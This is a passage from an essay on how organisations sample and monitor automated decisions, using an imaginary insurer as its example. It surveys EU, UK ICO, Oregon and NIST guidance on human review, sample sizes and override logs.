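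The imaginary insurer would probably fall outside these rules anyway, because for insurance Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health policies, not the settlement of motor or storm claims. Data protection law already gives people a right to human intervention in some fully automated decisions. That right may help customers who use it, but it does little to show staff what happens to those who don't.

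### Official advice on sampling and monitoring

Regulators' guidance is more practical than the law, and some of it resembles the five measures. The European Union's TechDispatch accepts that people often can't review every automated decision and that an organisation may have to review a sample instead. It warns that sampling finds errors only after they have taken effect, and that people whose cases fall outside the sample may get no redress. Searching the log for similar errors reduces the second problem.

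The same document recommends planted test items and quick questions that check whether overseers know what is going on. It also presents a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux to keep supervisors impartial through fixed terms or rotation. The document offers practical advice and no legal interpretation, so an organisation can ignore it without breaking the law.

In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) asks organisations to document their sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and tolerance for error. ICO's *Human review* also calls for a log of overrides with reasons, manageable caseloads and independent reviewers. Its optional measures include a fallback to manual work and "mystery shopping", in which a tester gives misleading information to a reviewer who disagrees with the AI, to see whether the reviewer's judgement is meaningful.

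The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) says that sampling may count as sufficient human review for repetitive work, such as using AI to read scanned text. It sets no sample size, so an agency that checked ten pages in a million could claim to have sampled. Even if all ten pages were correct, that would be consistent with an error rate of 26 per cent.

The fullest account of what remains unknown is a NIST report by Rao and colleagues, which draws on three workshops with more than 200 participants and a review of 87 papers. They describe best practice in monitoring deployed AI as "nascent". Participants reported that they lacked trusted standards and good sets of correct answers, and that they struggled to detect drift or to expand human review as fast as the systems they were monitoring. The report lists how to balance automated monitoring with human-validated monitoring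 among its open questions.

The report collects expert opinion and doesn't test any method, so the insurer can't use it to choose between auditing 32 claims a day and 143. In June, NIST (2026) also announced a mathematical proof, based on Kurt Gödel's work on incompleteness, in support of continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems. The proof is a reason to keep monitoring a system after its release, but it doesn't settle how much of the monitoring people should do.
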